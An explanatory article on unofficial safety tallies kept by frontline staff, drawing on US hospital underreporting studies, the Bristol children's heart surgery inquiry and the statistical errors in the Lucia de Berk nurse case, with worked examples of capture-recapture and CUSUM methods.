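# Unofficial safety records kept by frontline staff: what they reveal and where they mislead

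## Official monitoring and the records staff keep beside it

People who work directly with a system often know about problems that their organisation's formal records leave out, and some keep their own records. Bed management in England's National Health Service (NHS) is a small example. Hospital managers meet up to four times a day to review an almost real-time display of how many beds are free and how many patients need one. Sutton, Tarrant and colleagues (2025), in *How do staff work in NHS hospital operations management meetings*, observed 29 of these meetings at three hospital organisations. One manager told them that surgery might show a shortage of 23 beds because its figures count all 23 people waiting for assessment as admissions, when experience suggests that at least half will go home. Another said the display does not show staffing problems, so managers have to ask about them.

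Unlike those managers, who kept much of what they knew in their heads, nurses write much of it down. In *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, Ngin found that most documents nurses produce for administrative purposes enter the patient's medical record, while most notes they make for clinical work do not. The nurses found the clinical notes more useful.

Official monitoring means the measurements, reports and reviews that an organisation or regulator formally sets up to detect problems. Examples include hospital incident forms, road crash statistics and an AI company's evaluations, which are prepared tests of a model's abilities or behaviour, usually run before release. An unofficial tally is a record of problems that staff or other practitioners start on their own initiative, outside official monitoring, such as a notebook, a spreadsheet or a shared message thread.

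A tally usually starts as a safety signal, which is information that suggests a possible hazard and deserves investigation but does not prove the hazard exists. Many of its entries may be near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as when a nurse spots a wrong dose before the patient takes it. Turning the count into a rate requires a denominator, the number of opportunities for the event, such as operations, miles or sessions with a software tool. Six wrong doses among 60 patients call for a different response than six among 6,000, and a notebook that lists only the six errors does not show which situation applies. Small numbers of events also cluster by chance. The tally is also subject to selection effects, because the person keeping it is more likely to notice some events than others, or to think them worth recording.

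An unofficial tally is easy to confuse with an incident report, whistleblowing or a public incident database. An incident report is official even when a nurse writes it on her own initiative, because she uses her employer's form and definitions and someone is responsible for reading it. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. The keeper of a tally doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing and may never show the list to anyone, but if the tally later becomes a whistleblower's evidence, legal protection starts to matter. A public incident database gathers cases from many places and sorts them under one scheme for anyone to consult. Its editors depend on cases that have already come to light, whereas the keeper of a tally was usually present and can record events that no newspaper or regulator hears about.

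### How much hospital reporting misses

Underreporting occurs when events that meet a reporting system's criteria are not reported to it. Measuring it requires another way of finding those events. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), a federal watchdog, has measured it twice for hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans.

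HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients discharged from hospitals in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors then reviewed 420 cases in full. The doctors identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. Investigators sent each hospital a description of its events and asked whether any of its incident reporting systems had captured them. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40 (14%).

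Staff were no more reliable at reporting the most serious events. They had reported only 2 of the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death, and the unreported ones included four fatal cases of bleeding after treatment with blood-thinning drugs. The true reporting rate may have been somewhat higher, because the hospitals were answering two years after the events and some may have lost old reports or hesitated to hand them over, but a great many reports would have to be missing to change the overall finding.

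The follow-up, published in July 2025, covered patients discharged in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals responded about 266 of them, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Hospitals had captured 94 of these 266 (35%). The main report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, takes its title from the 49% that hospitals had definitely missed. Investigators could not establish whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The capture rate in 2018 was therefore between 35% and 51%, compared with 14% ten years earlier.

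The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the later study counted an event as captured if it appeared in an incident reporting system or any other surveillance system. Fierce Healthcare reported that hospitals had most often flagged the captured events through a review of medical records (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). Much of the large apparent improvement may therefore have come from hospitals searching their own data, and the comparison does not show whether frontline staff had become more willing to report.

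### Why events go missing

An event enters the official count only if it is serious enough to qualify, and someone recognises it as something the system is meant to record and has the time and courage to report it.

In both studies, staff most often failed to report events because they did not recognize them as reportable. In 2012 hospital administrators told HHS OIG that staff had probably not perceived 62% of all the events as reportable, in some cases because there was no visible error, and in others because the harm was an expected side effect or was common. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events connected with catheters, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, but a catheter infection looks like part of ordinary care. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff in the later study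 did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease.

HHS OIG recommended a list of potentially reportable events in 2012 and a shared set of definitions in 2025. In August 2026, its public tracker still listed the 2025 recommendation as unimplemented. Clear categories would probably help, but events that fit them can still go unreported. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of the office's work, lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of their Medicare residents' falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay.

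Other events have a category but fall below its threshold. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) reports that some hospitals tracked only events that caused serious injury or death, or that appeared on an official list. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report harm, but most required reports only for a narrow set of serious events. Road statistics that begin with a crash similarly omit a car that mounts the pavement and hits nobody. Staff who leave such events out are not underreporting in the strict sense, because they have broken no rule. These systems exclude near misses by design, even frequent or instructive ones.

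Hospitals do not always report even the events above the threshold. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured in the later study, federal programmes or state law required them to pass on 15, and they passed on 5. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. HHS OIG attributed the missed reports largely to confusion over the criteria.

Reporting also takes time, and staff who see nothing come of their reports have a reason to skip the next one. In 2012, 25% of all events were of a type that staff commonly reported but had not reported in that instance. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report the event. Of the 40 events that staff did report, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after 5. In the later study, HHS OIG had enough information to follow up 48 captured events, of which hospitals had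 investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

On his Lean Blog, the management consultant Mark Graban connects these numbers with research by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin, who names fear and futility as the two main reasons employees keep quiet. Graban thinks the hospital findings point mostly to futility, and the low rate of follow-up fits that reading. But the 2012 explanations came from administrators, who are unlikely to tell a federal inspector that nurses are afraid of blame. Their not mentioning fear is therefore weak evidence that the nurses weren't afraid.

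Finally, an event can pass all these tests and still go unnoticed because the figures are averaged. Suppose a hospital has 20 wards with 100 patients each, and 2 in every 100 patients normally suffer harm. If one ward's figure rises to 8, the rate for the whole hospital rises only from 2.0% to 2.3%. The board would see a small fluctuation even though staff on that ward were seeing four times the usual harm.

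Two English scandals show how poorly official summaries can reflect care on the wards. At the Morecambe Bay maternity unit, poor care played a part in the deaths of 11 babies and one mother. An independent panel warned that high-level measures may not be sensitive to underlying risks, as Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods (2015) recount in *Beyond metrics?*. The regulator rated Mid Staffordshire "good" when the hospital's culture did not support safe care, as a public inquiry later found. The hospital's high mortality figures did point to trouble, but its board attributed them to coding problems, as Millar, Freeman and Mannion (2015) report in *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety*.

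### What clinical records are for

HHS OIG's doctors worked from medical records, so they could find only harm that had left some trace in the notes. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel argued in "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, that gaps in a clinical file need not be a sign of carelessness. *Why do people expect the truth from case records?* (2011), a blog post about Garfinkel's obituary, summarizes his view that professionals write notes that show them in a good light, and that the notes still serve their colleagues, who know what really happened and need only a reminder.

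On this view, a sparse note can work well for the people who treat the patient even if it is a poor source for an inspector or a statistician. Adding detail would take the clinician time, tell her colleagues nothing new, and might give outsiders material for criticism. Fuller official records are therefore against the interests of the people who have to write them, so a new form will not necessarily produce fuller information.

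The argument also applies to unofficial tallies. A nurse's private list is a reminder to someone who was there. An entry that reads "pump again, bay 3" may be clear to her but useless to an investigator a year later, who cannot tell whether the pump failed, whether it was the same pump as last time, or whether a patient was attached to it. She has less need to make the entry look respectable because she does not expect a superior to read it, but that does not make it complete.

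### Soft intelligence

Managers can ask staff about what the records leave out. Soft intelligence means seeking out and interpreting information that is hard to count, such as staff worries and impressions. Martin and colleagues studied how senior people in the English NHS did this. In 2011 they interviewed 107 people, mostly managers and senior clinicians, with a smaller number from regulators, policy bodies and universities.

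The leaders had little doubt that they needed such information. One chief executive said that what happens on the wards day to day tends to be "very invisible". Others complained that the NHS adds a measure for each new problem and never drops an old one, so the dashboards grow until things get lost in them. They valued unprompted emails from staff and conversations on the wards. A patient safety manager described visiting a ward for some other reason and asking the sister, a nurse or the housekeeper whether anything had happened that day.

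Leaders found it hard to decide which remarks to act on. A complaint might reveal a serious hazard, or it might come from someone who had had a bad day or who complained habitually. Many leaders waited until they had heard the same thing from several people. This helps them avoid acting on minor grumbles, but they may miss a warning from the only person who has noticed a new problem. It works worst where poor care has become so normal that most staff no longer remark on it. One interviewee, who had been appalled by the nurses' attitude when visiting a relative in hospital, reflected that people who work in such a place may not even see a reason to blow the whistle. An unofficial tally has the same weakness, because its keeper records only what still seems wrong to her.

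Other leaders checked what they heard against the official figures. One head of patient safety said that if someone complained about dirty wards, her team would check the infection rates or carry out a survey or an audit. The infection rate is a proxy measure here, an easily counted stand-in for cleanliness, and a ward can be filthy for months before infections rise. Anyone who drops the complaint because the infection rate looks normal loses the information that the official figures lack, which was the complaint's whole value.

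Leaders often treated patients' stories differently. They tended to think patients had no standard to judge care by, and used their accounts mainly to persuade people who had not been moved by the numbers. One hospital already knew that patients were staying too long, but its finance director said he finally saw what the figures on his desk meant when he was taken to the bedside of one such patient.

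Some organisations tried to collect opinions more evenly by giving patients cards to fill in when they left or by inviting patients picked at random to comment. This reduces the bias from hearing only those who speak up. But managers choose the questions in advance, so they hear less about problems they have not thought of. Martin and colleagues saw more promise in open forums and "listening clinics", where patients, relatives and staff raise whatever they like and managers work out with them what it means. These take a lot of time, and their results are hard to predict or repeat.

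The study relies on leaders' accounts of their own practice, and it did not test whether any of these methods finds more hazards than another. Its criticism of the filters is still persuasive. A warning that comes from one person and matches no official figure may be the most valuable kind, or it may be a mistake. A manager cannot tell which from the warning alone, so someone has to go and look.

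### Comparing two lists

Written staff observations allow a more exact check, called capture-recapture. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then seeing what share of a second catch is marked. It can also estimate the total number of events from two lists.

Suppose that over the same period a hospital's official system holds 40 events, a staff tally holds 30, and 12 events appear in both. The official system therefore caught 12 of the 30 events that staff noted, or 40%. If it caught all other events at the same rate, then its 40 entries are 40% of the total, and the total is 100. As a formula:

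estimated total = (official entries × staff entries) / entries in both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

| | On the staff tally | Not on the staff tally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the official system | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not in the official system | 18 | 42 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
| Total | 30 | 70 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 58 different events. Nobody recorded the other 42, a number inferred from the overlap between the lists.

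The inference requires the two lists to be independent, meaning that an event on one is neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. Real lists seldom meet this condition. A patient's collapse in a corridor will probably appear on both, and a slow infection on neither. Suppose there were actually 150 events, 50 conspicuous and 100 quiet. The official system records 30 conspicuous events and 10 quiet ones, and staff record 20 and 10, so the totals are 40 and 30 as before. If the lists are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 12 conspicuous events (50 × 0.6 × 0.4) and 1 quiet one (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). The formula then gives 40 × 30 / 13, or about 92 events. This estimate misses more than a third of the events and implies that the official system caught 43% of them, when it caught 27%.

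HHS OIG's 14% figure is the first step of the same calculation, with the doctors' review of medical records as the second list. If harm that is clear from a patient's notes is also more likely to prompt an incident report, hospitals captured less than 14% of all harm.

The formula can also overestimate the total, because vague entries are hard to match and each missed match reduces the overlap. With 3 matches instead of 12, it gives 400. If staff deliberately record only what the official form has no box for, their tally will barely overlap with the official list. The tally may be entirely accurate, but the formula cannot turn it into a usable total, and with no overlap it would require dividing by zero.

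## An anaesthetist's count of children's deaths at Bristol, 1988–1995

Surgeons at Bristol Royal Infirmary, a teaching hospital in south-west England, logged children's deaths after heart surgery. The hospital gave the totals in its annual reports, and a national register received the figures. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there, still started his own unofficial tally. Six years passed between his first doubts and the death that brought the operations almost to a halt.

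A public inquiry under Professor Ian Kennedy investigated the case between October 1998 and July 2001, according to BRI Inquiry's *Summary*. BRI Inquiry's *Introduction* explains that the service had started at a disadvantage. In 1984 the government made Bristol one of nine centres with central funding for heart surgery on children under one. Concentrating rare cases in a few hospitals was supposed to give each enough practice, but Bristol never reached the intended number of cases. Open-heart operations, in which a bypass machine pumps the blood while the heart is stopped, took place at the Infirmary among adult patients, while the children's heart specialists worked at a separate hospital. The two surgeons, James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana, also operated on adults.

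Bolsin arrived as a consultant in September 1988 and soon noticed that operations took longer, and kept children on the bypass machine longer, than those he had seen at the Brompton Hospital in London. Operating time is only a proxy for the quality of surgery, but an anaesthetist is well placed to observe it. In autumn 1989 he took his concerns to Cedric Prys-Roberts, Bristol's professor of anaesthesia, who advised him to keep a record. The BRI Inquiry's chronology, *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns*, shows that he had good reason to worry.

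### Official figures that nobody had to act on

These are the death rates after open-heart surgery on children under one that Bristol's doctors had at the time, or could have had, with the nearest national figure:

| Period | Bristol | UK register |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–86 | 26.5% | 21.8% (1984) |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% (1984–87) |
| 1989/90 annual report | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% (1990) |
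| 1992–93 | 15% (8 of 53) | 14% (1992) |

The yearly death rates varied widely because the unit treated few babies, and the low rate in 1990 could be cited as reassurance. Pooling the years gave a more stable rate. In a table that the surgeons themselves had prepared by mid-1991, Bristol's rate for 1984–89 was 32.2%, against 21.2% nationally.

The annual reports circulated inside the hospital, but nobody had a duty to respond to them, and they stopped after 1989/90 because the doctor responsible no longer had time. The surgeons' own logs were more detailed. Wisheart had kept his since 1975. In the BRI Inquiry's *Statistics Relating to the Clinical Performance of Paediatric Cardiac Surgical Services*, he calls it "highly reliable" and says he used it to monitor his own performance, which left him to interpret the results that were in question.

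The national register belonged to the surgeons' professional society and supplied an average for comparison, but before 1991 surgeons were reluctant to let the Department of Health see individual units' returns. The advisory group that oversaw the specially funded centres did receive some death rates. Its medical secretary, Norman Halliday, told the inquiry that he lacked the "machinery" to analyse them, and the group focused mainly on funding and the number of operations. In 1989 a report to Halliday showed Bristol as one of two units with higher mortality than the rest. The following July, Sir Terence English, president of the Royal College of Surgeons, told the group that Bristol should keep its status and do more operations.

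The group had another chance in 1992. A working party again recommended Bristol, although a table in its report showed that the unit had the worst results of any centre. English noticed this only after John Zorab, a doctor at a neighbouring hospital, wrote to him about "great anxieties" among colleagues at the Infirmary. English said he then telephoned Halliday about the death rates. Halliday said that English never mentioned mortality, and that he himself thought the problem was the familiar one of too few patients. The group ended the special status of all the centres that month because too many hospitals were doing the work, and Bristol carried on operating.

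The BRI Inquiry called Bristol "awash with data" yet uninformed. The deaths had reached the official figures, so underreporting was not the main problem, but no organisation was responsible for asking whether there were too many. The Department thought quality was the hospital's business, the medical colleges thought it was the employer's or the Department's, and others left it to the individual doctor.

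### Bolsin and Black's figures

At first Bolsin relied on the unit's numbers. In August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, the general manager and later chief executive, that mortality among children under one was "one of the highest in the country". The BRI Inquiry's *Concerns 1990* shows that the remark came in the fourth paragraph of a letter about the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust. Roylance read it as part of the argument about trust status, and said he was used to staff exaggerating when they wanted improvements.

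Bolsin testified that Wisheart then summoned him and angrily warned that his future in Bristol would not be secure if he took such information outside the unit. Wisheart said this meeting never happened. A theatre nurse, Kay Armstrong, remembered Bolsin telling her about a confrontation, and she had noticed a frostiness between the two men. Her evidence supports Bolsin's account, but she did not witness the confrontation herself.

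The tally proper began in July 1992, when Bolsin and Andrew Black, a lecturer in anaesthesia with statistical expertise, started to tabulate 233 children's operations. They used theatre logbooks and the records of the technicians who ran the bypass machine. Black's daughter, a student on her summer holiday, extracted the details, including the type of operation, time on bypass, days in intensive care and whether the child survived. Counsel to the inquiry suggested to Bolsin that this breached patients' confidentiality if she had no authority to see the records. Bolsin said he had assumed she had authority and had not asked.

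The records used 69 different descriptions of operations. In 1993 Alison Hayes, a newly appointed children's heart specialist, sorted the operations into the categories of the national register, except for 39 with missing or incomplete information. This was a simple form of risk adjustment, which means comparing hospitals only after allowing for how likely their patients were to die. If one operation normally kills 2% of patients and another kills 20%, a hospital that performs 80 of the first and 20 of the second should expect 5.6 deaths, and one with the opposite mix should expect 16.4. Crude death rates would make the second hospital look about three times as dangerous, even though both are typical.

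In all, 42 of the 233 children had died (18%). Most types of operation were too rare to compare with the national figures, but five were common enough. Two of these gave no cause for concern. The other three looked bad:

| Operation to repair | Deaths at Bristol | Deaths expected at the 1991 national rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular septal defect (a hole between the lower chambers) | 6 of 47 (13%) | 1.6 (3.4%) |
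| Tetralogy of Fallot (four defects that occur together) | 8 of 29 (28%) | 2.0 (6.8%) |
| Atrioventricular septal defect (a hole in the centre of the heart) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 2.5 (13.9%) |

### Who saw them

Black and Bolsin showed the results to colleagues from early 1993, but never to the two surgeons. Sally Masey, another heart anaesthetist, was one of the first to see them, having come across them by chance. In the BRI Inquiry's *Concerns 1993*, she recalls objecting that secrecy would make the figures less accurate. Bolsin replied that the surgeons might cut off his access to information if they knew. Masey tested this the next day by asking Dhasmana for his latest results. He handed them over immediately and asked her not to show them to Bolsin.

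The senior doctors whom Bolsin approached mostly took him seriously and passed the problem on. John Farndon, the professor of surgery, said the figures needed validating and sharing with everyone involved. Christopher Monk, who managed the anaesthetists, was worried too, but thought the figures too weak to show Wisheart. In December 1993 Farndon and Gianni Angelini, the professor of cardiac surgery, went to see Wisheart themselves. Angelini said Bolsin's data lay on the table between them, but neither Farndon nor Wisheart remembered any data.

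Bolsin also missed opportunities to raise his concerns. In January 1994 he attended a special meeting about results and presented nothing. A colleague, Stephen Pryn, presented hastily prepared figures, mixed up two age groups and was told his data must be "rubbish". That April, Monk arranged a dinner for Wisheart, Angelini and Bolsin and asked whether anyone had concerns. Neither Bolsin nor Angelini answered, and the conversation turned to football. Three days later Wisheart told the hospital's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children.

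In April 1992 Bolsin showed some provisional figures to Phil Hammond, a trainee family doctor. Hammond was also writing about the unit in the satirical magazine *Private Eye*, but Bolsin said he did not know this. In July 1994 Bolsin gave an envelope of data to Peter Doyle, a medical officer at the Department of Health, who was in a taxi to the station. Doyle filed it unread, which the inquiry called seriously inappropriate, but he wrote to Bristol asking for reassurance. Roylance replied that the board was aware of the problem, although nobody had told the board.

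The crisis came over the arterial switch, an operation for children whose two main arteries are connected the wrong way round. Dhasmana had poor results with newborns, retrained in Birmingham and gave up the newborn operation in 1993, but continued with older children. On 11 January 1995 nine doctors met to discuss whether he should operate the next day on Joshua Loveday, who was 18 months old. They agreed that there was no clinical reason to stop, since Dhasmana's results with older children were acceptable. Bolsin still objected, on other grounds. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an outside review of the unit but did not tell the meeting. The BRI Inquiry had little doubt that the doctors would have called off the operation if he had told them.

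Joshua died on the operating table. Doyle urged the hospital to stop operating on infants, two outside specialists carried out a review, and Bristol sent urgent complex cases elsewhere until a new surgeon started in May. The death that finally forced a response came during a switch operation, and Bolsin and Black's 1992 figures had included too few of those to judge. One more death would have changed the statistics very little, but the hospital could hardly treat this one as unforeseen, because Angelini had objected in writing and Bolsin had telephoned Doyle the day before.

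### Was the tally right?

The inquiry judged Bolsin's data "broadly accurate", apart from one significant error in which four deaths were wrongly placed in the ventricular septal defect group. If four of the group's six deaths belonged elsewhere, its true death rate was about 4% or 5%, close to the national figure, and Bolsin and Black withdrew the comparison. The error also led John Vann Jones, the new director of cardiac services, to doubt the rest of the data. When he saw the figures in November 1993, he knew at once that so many deaths from a low-risk operation could not be right. He said he asked Bolsin to check them and come back, but Bolsin did not recall being asked to return.

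Vann Jones also argued that these operations were a small part of the unit's work and that every doctor has bad runs. That objection is fair for the atrioventricular defects. If each child had faced the national risk of 13.9%, five or more deaths in 18 operations would happen about once in 11 times. The objection is much weaker for tetralogy of Fallot, where eight or more deaths in 29 operations would happen roughly once in 1,900 times. Luck is a poor explanation for the tetralogy deaths, even allowing that Bolsin and Black looked at five operations and drew attention to the worst.

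That calculation assumes that they did not choose the period because it was bad, but the evidence about the dates is inconsistent. Black said the operations took place between October 1991 and July 1992, while the inquiry's main report puts them in 1991 and 1992. The unit reported only 147 open-heart operations on children in the whole of 1992–93, so 233 in ten months seems too many. Masey remembered that the Fallot figures included 1990, when she knew deaths had been unusually high. If a cluster of deaths in 1990 helped to prompt the count and was then included in it, that selection made the rate look worse than it was.

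Wisheart attributed the poor results to case mix, maintaining that Bristol's patients were sicker than other hospitals' patients. Comparing results for the same operation answers part of this objection, but two children having the same operation can still face very different risks. The surgeons had used the argument to reassure Welsh officials in the 1980s without independent evidence to support it, and the inquiry found none either. A colleague, Alan Bryan, described a habit of explaining bad results by the severity of the cases instead of trying to improve them. The inquiry did, however, find indirect statistical support for the claim that Bristol accepted children with Down's syndrome whom other units were less inclined to treat. These children often have atrioventricular septal defects, so case mix may have mattered most for repairs of this defect, where Bolsin's evidence was already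 thinnest.

The inquiry understood why Bolsin avoided Wisheart, who was the senior surgeon and the hospital's medical director. But it regretted that he never approached Dhasmana, who readily admitted his own failings. Sheila Willatts, who ran the intensive care unit, thought an open audit would have been much stronger, but that the personalities in cardiac surgery made one impossible. Marc de Leval, a surgeon at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, told the inquiry that similar queries there would have led to an open discussion, whatever the figures. De Leval's standard is the better one for a safety signal. Bolsin's figures could not have settled whether Bristol was unsafe, but they were easily good enough to justify comparing them with the surgeons' logs. The inquiry concluded that he "persisted and he was right to do so".

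### The inquiry's own count

The inquiry's statisticians had six main sources: national hospital admissions data, the surgeons' register, the hospital's administrative system, the children's medical records, the surgeons' logs and a regional register of congenital heart disease. They checked these against the bypass technicians' log and national death records. In *Commissioned Analysis of Surgical Performance Using Routine Data*, Spiegelhalter, Aylin and colleagues say the sources were inconsistent and of mediocre quality. Using several partly made up for this, because a fault in one might not appear in another.

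Like Bolsin and Black, the statisticians estimated how many children would have died if Bristol had matched other centres, and subtracted that number from the deaths that occurred. From 1991 to 1995, the difference was 30 to 35 deaths for open-heart surgery on children under one. Dyer (2001), in *Bristol inquiry condemns hospital's “club culture”*, reports that mortality in this age group was probably double the rate for England as a whole. The estimate of 30 to 35 deaths applies to the group and cannot identify which children would have lived elsewhere.

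Bristol's small caseload explained few of the excess deaths. The inquiry's paper on surgical volume, *An investigation into the relationship between...*, estimated that it might explain 12% of the excess in the admissions data and 17% in the surgeons' register. Reviewers of a sample of case notes found no major problems with surgical technique but did find problems with the organisation of care, particularly in intensive care. Bolsin's figures had given Bryan the impression that Wisheart's death rate was far higher than Dhasmana's, but the inquiry's statisticians saw no marked difference between the two for similar operations. The tally correctly showed that too many children were dying but was a poor guide to the reason, which is especially dangerous when a count seems to implicate one person.

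### Telling bad luck from a high death rate

Doctors at Bristol repeatedly faced the problem that a few deaths prove nothing, but waiting for more means more children die. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is designed for this problem. In its simplest form, it plots the number of deaths so far minus the number expected. If the expected risk is 10%, each survivor moves the line down by 0.1 and each death moves it up by 0.9. With risk adjustment, the step depends on the patient's risk, so a child's death adds 0.97 if the risk was 3% and 0.6 if it was 40%.

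Two hypothetical hospitals each lose 5 of their first 20 patients, when 2 deaths would be expected. Hospital A has the normal 10% risk and has been unlucky, while Hospital B's true risk is 20%.

| Operations | Expected deaths | A: deaths | A: chart | B: deaths | B: chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 | +3 | 5 | +3 |
| 40 | 4 | 7 | +3 | 8 | +4 |
| 60 | 6 | 9 | +3 | 13 | +7 |
| 80 | 8 | 10 | +2 | 16 | +8 |
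| 100 | 10 | 12 | +2 | 21 | +11 |

After 20 operations nobody can tell A and B apart, and about one typical hospital in 23 would start this badly or worse. A's line then goes flat because its bad luck does not continue, while B's keeps climbing. The hospital draws an alarm line in advance. Setting it low catches problems early but also leads to investigations of surgeons who were only unlucky. Setting it high spares those surgeons, but more patients die before anyone looks. Many versions of the chart also stop the plotted line from falling below zero, so that years of good results cannot hide a later decline.

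Going by the pooled figures, a chart started at Bristol in 1984 would probably have given a clear warning around 1990. The death rate was 32.2% against 21.2% nationally, so the line would have risen by 11 for every 100 operations on babies. Luck alone would produce a rise that large about once in 100 times. Bristol did very few of these operations in 1984 and 53 in 1992–93, so reaching 100 took several years. The warning would not have come much earlier than the surgeons' own pooled table, but doctors would have agreed beforehand what level required an investigation, and a line past that level is harder to explain away than a percentage in an annual report.

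The statisticians later applied continuous monitoring to the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered his patients. According to the *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, they found that proper analysis could have flagged him as unusual after about 40 deaths, possibly saving more than 200 lives. Even a good chart can flag a problem only after patients have died, so it cannot replace listening to a colleague who thinks something is wrong.

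### What followed

In 1998 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found Wisheart, Dhasmana and Roylance guilty of serious professional misconduct. It struck off Wisheart and Roylance and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years. By 2002 Bolsin was running a department at Geelong Hospital in Australia. In *Mortality and volume of cases in paediatric cardiac surgery* (2002), a letter to the *BMJ*, he wrote that new statistics again confirmed Bristol's poor results. The inquiry believed that the whistleblowing law Parliament passed in 1998 would not have protected him if he had gone public.

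Cardiac surgeons had once hesitated to show the Department of Health the results of individual units, but they later led efforts to publish death rates for hospitals and surgeons. Published rates give outsiders the comparison that Bolsin had to assemble from logbooks. They also make risk adjustment more important, because a surgeon judged publicly on a crude death rate has a reason to turn away the sickest children.

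## Nurses' shifts and clusters of deaths: the de Berk and Letby cases

Bolsin and Black sorted deaths at Bristol by type of operation, but staff who suspect a colleague sort them by who was on duty. Such a count can become evidence in a murder trial. Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, spent more than six years in prison after one such count, and a court later acquitted her of all charges. Lucy Letby, an English nurse, is serving life sentences for murdering seven babies. Her case also began when colleagues noticed how often she had been present, but the prosecution had other evidence and her convictions stand.

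### The case against Lucia de Berk

De Berk worked at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), describes months of gossip there about her hard childhood and striking personality. In September 2001 a child in her care died suddenly, and the hospital immediately declared the death unexpected. According to *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021), the head paediatrician already suspected her and had been building files on selected earlier events.

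People who already believed they had a serial killer on the ward then hurriedly listed the deaths and resuscitations they considered suspicious. They found eight since November 2000, all while de Berk was on duty. Investigators added figures from two wards of the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked several years earlier.

| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
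|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents on her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of at least that many | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 73 | 1 in 14 |

Police arrested de Berk in December 2001. Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, told the court that an innocent nurse had 1 chance in 342 million of being present at so many incidents. The number appeared throughout the Dutch press and convinced journalists who had doubted the case. On 24 March 2003 the court gave her a life sentence for four murders and three attempted murders.

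In 2004 the appeal judges raised the total to seven murders and three attempts. They wrote that their verdict rested on medical evidence and that no statistical calculation had played a part in it. But they required firm proof of only one or two murders, including one for which they had toxicological evidence. They treated the others as proven largely because so many incidents on one nurse's shifts seemed too improbable to be innocent, though they gave no number for this improbability that anyone could check. Several medical experts had also classed events as inexplicable expressly because she was there.

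### One in 342 million

The children's hospital contributed most of Elffers' figure. If eight incidents fall at random among 1,029 shifts, a nurse who works 142 of them will be present at all eight about once in 9 million times. Elffers multiplied this chance by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have come under suspicion in the same way. That gave 1 in 335,000. He made no such adjustment for the Red Cross wards, because de Berk was already the suspect when he came to them. Then he multiplied the three results together:

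1/335,000 × 1/73 × 1/14 ≈ 1/342,000,000

Multiplying the numbers was an elementary mistake. Each is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. The product gets smaller with every hospital a nurse has worked at, which makes her look guiltier even if her record is average. An average record gives a p-value of about 0.5, so a nurse who was average at 20 hospitals would have a product of 0.5^20, or less than 1 in a million.

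Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, accounts for how many are multiplied together. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado say it would have given 1 in 1,000 even on Elffers' own assumptions. That appears to be a mistake, because applying the method to his three probabilities gives about 1 in 1.6 million.

In *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) pooled the wards' data instead of multiplying the wards' separate probabilities. De Berk had worked 201 of the 1,734 shifts and been present at 14 of the 27 incidents. If incidents had fallen at random across shifts, she would have been present at about 3 on average, and the chance of 14 or more would have been 1 in 3.8 million. That is about 90 times Elffers' figure but still very small.

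Their other correction made far more difference. Elffers had assumed that every nurse has the same chance of an incident on a shift, an assumption that Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case*, also identify. Two of them had been expert witnesses for the defence. In practice nurses differ. An event could become an incident only after a nurse had called a doctor, so a cautious nurse would have more incidents than a relaxed one. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong therefore let the rate vary from nurse to nurse, following an exponential distribution, in which most nurses are below the average and a few are far above it. If a nurse with average risk would expect m incidents, the chance that a randomly chosen nurse has k or more is:

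(m / (1 + m))^k = (3.13 / 4.13)^14 ≈ 0.021, or 1 in 49

Under this model, about 1 nurse in 55 has at least four times the average incident rate. A nurse with four times the average rate would be expected to have 12 or 13 incidents in de Berk's 201 shifts.

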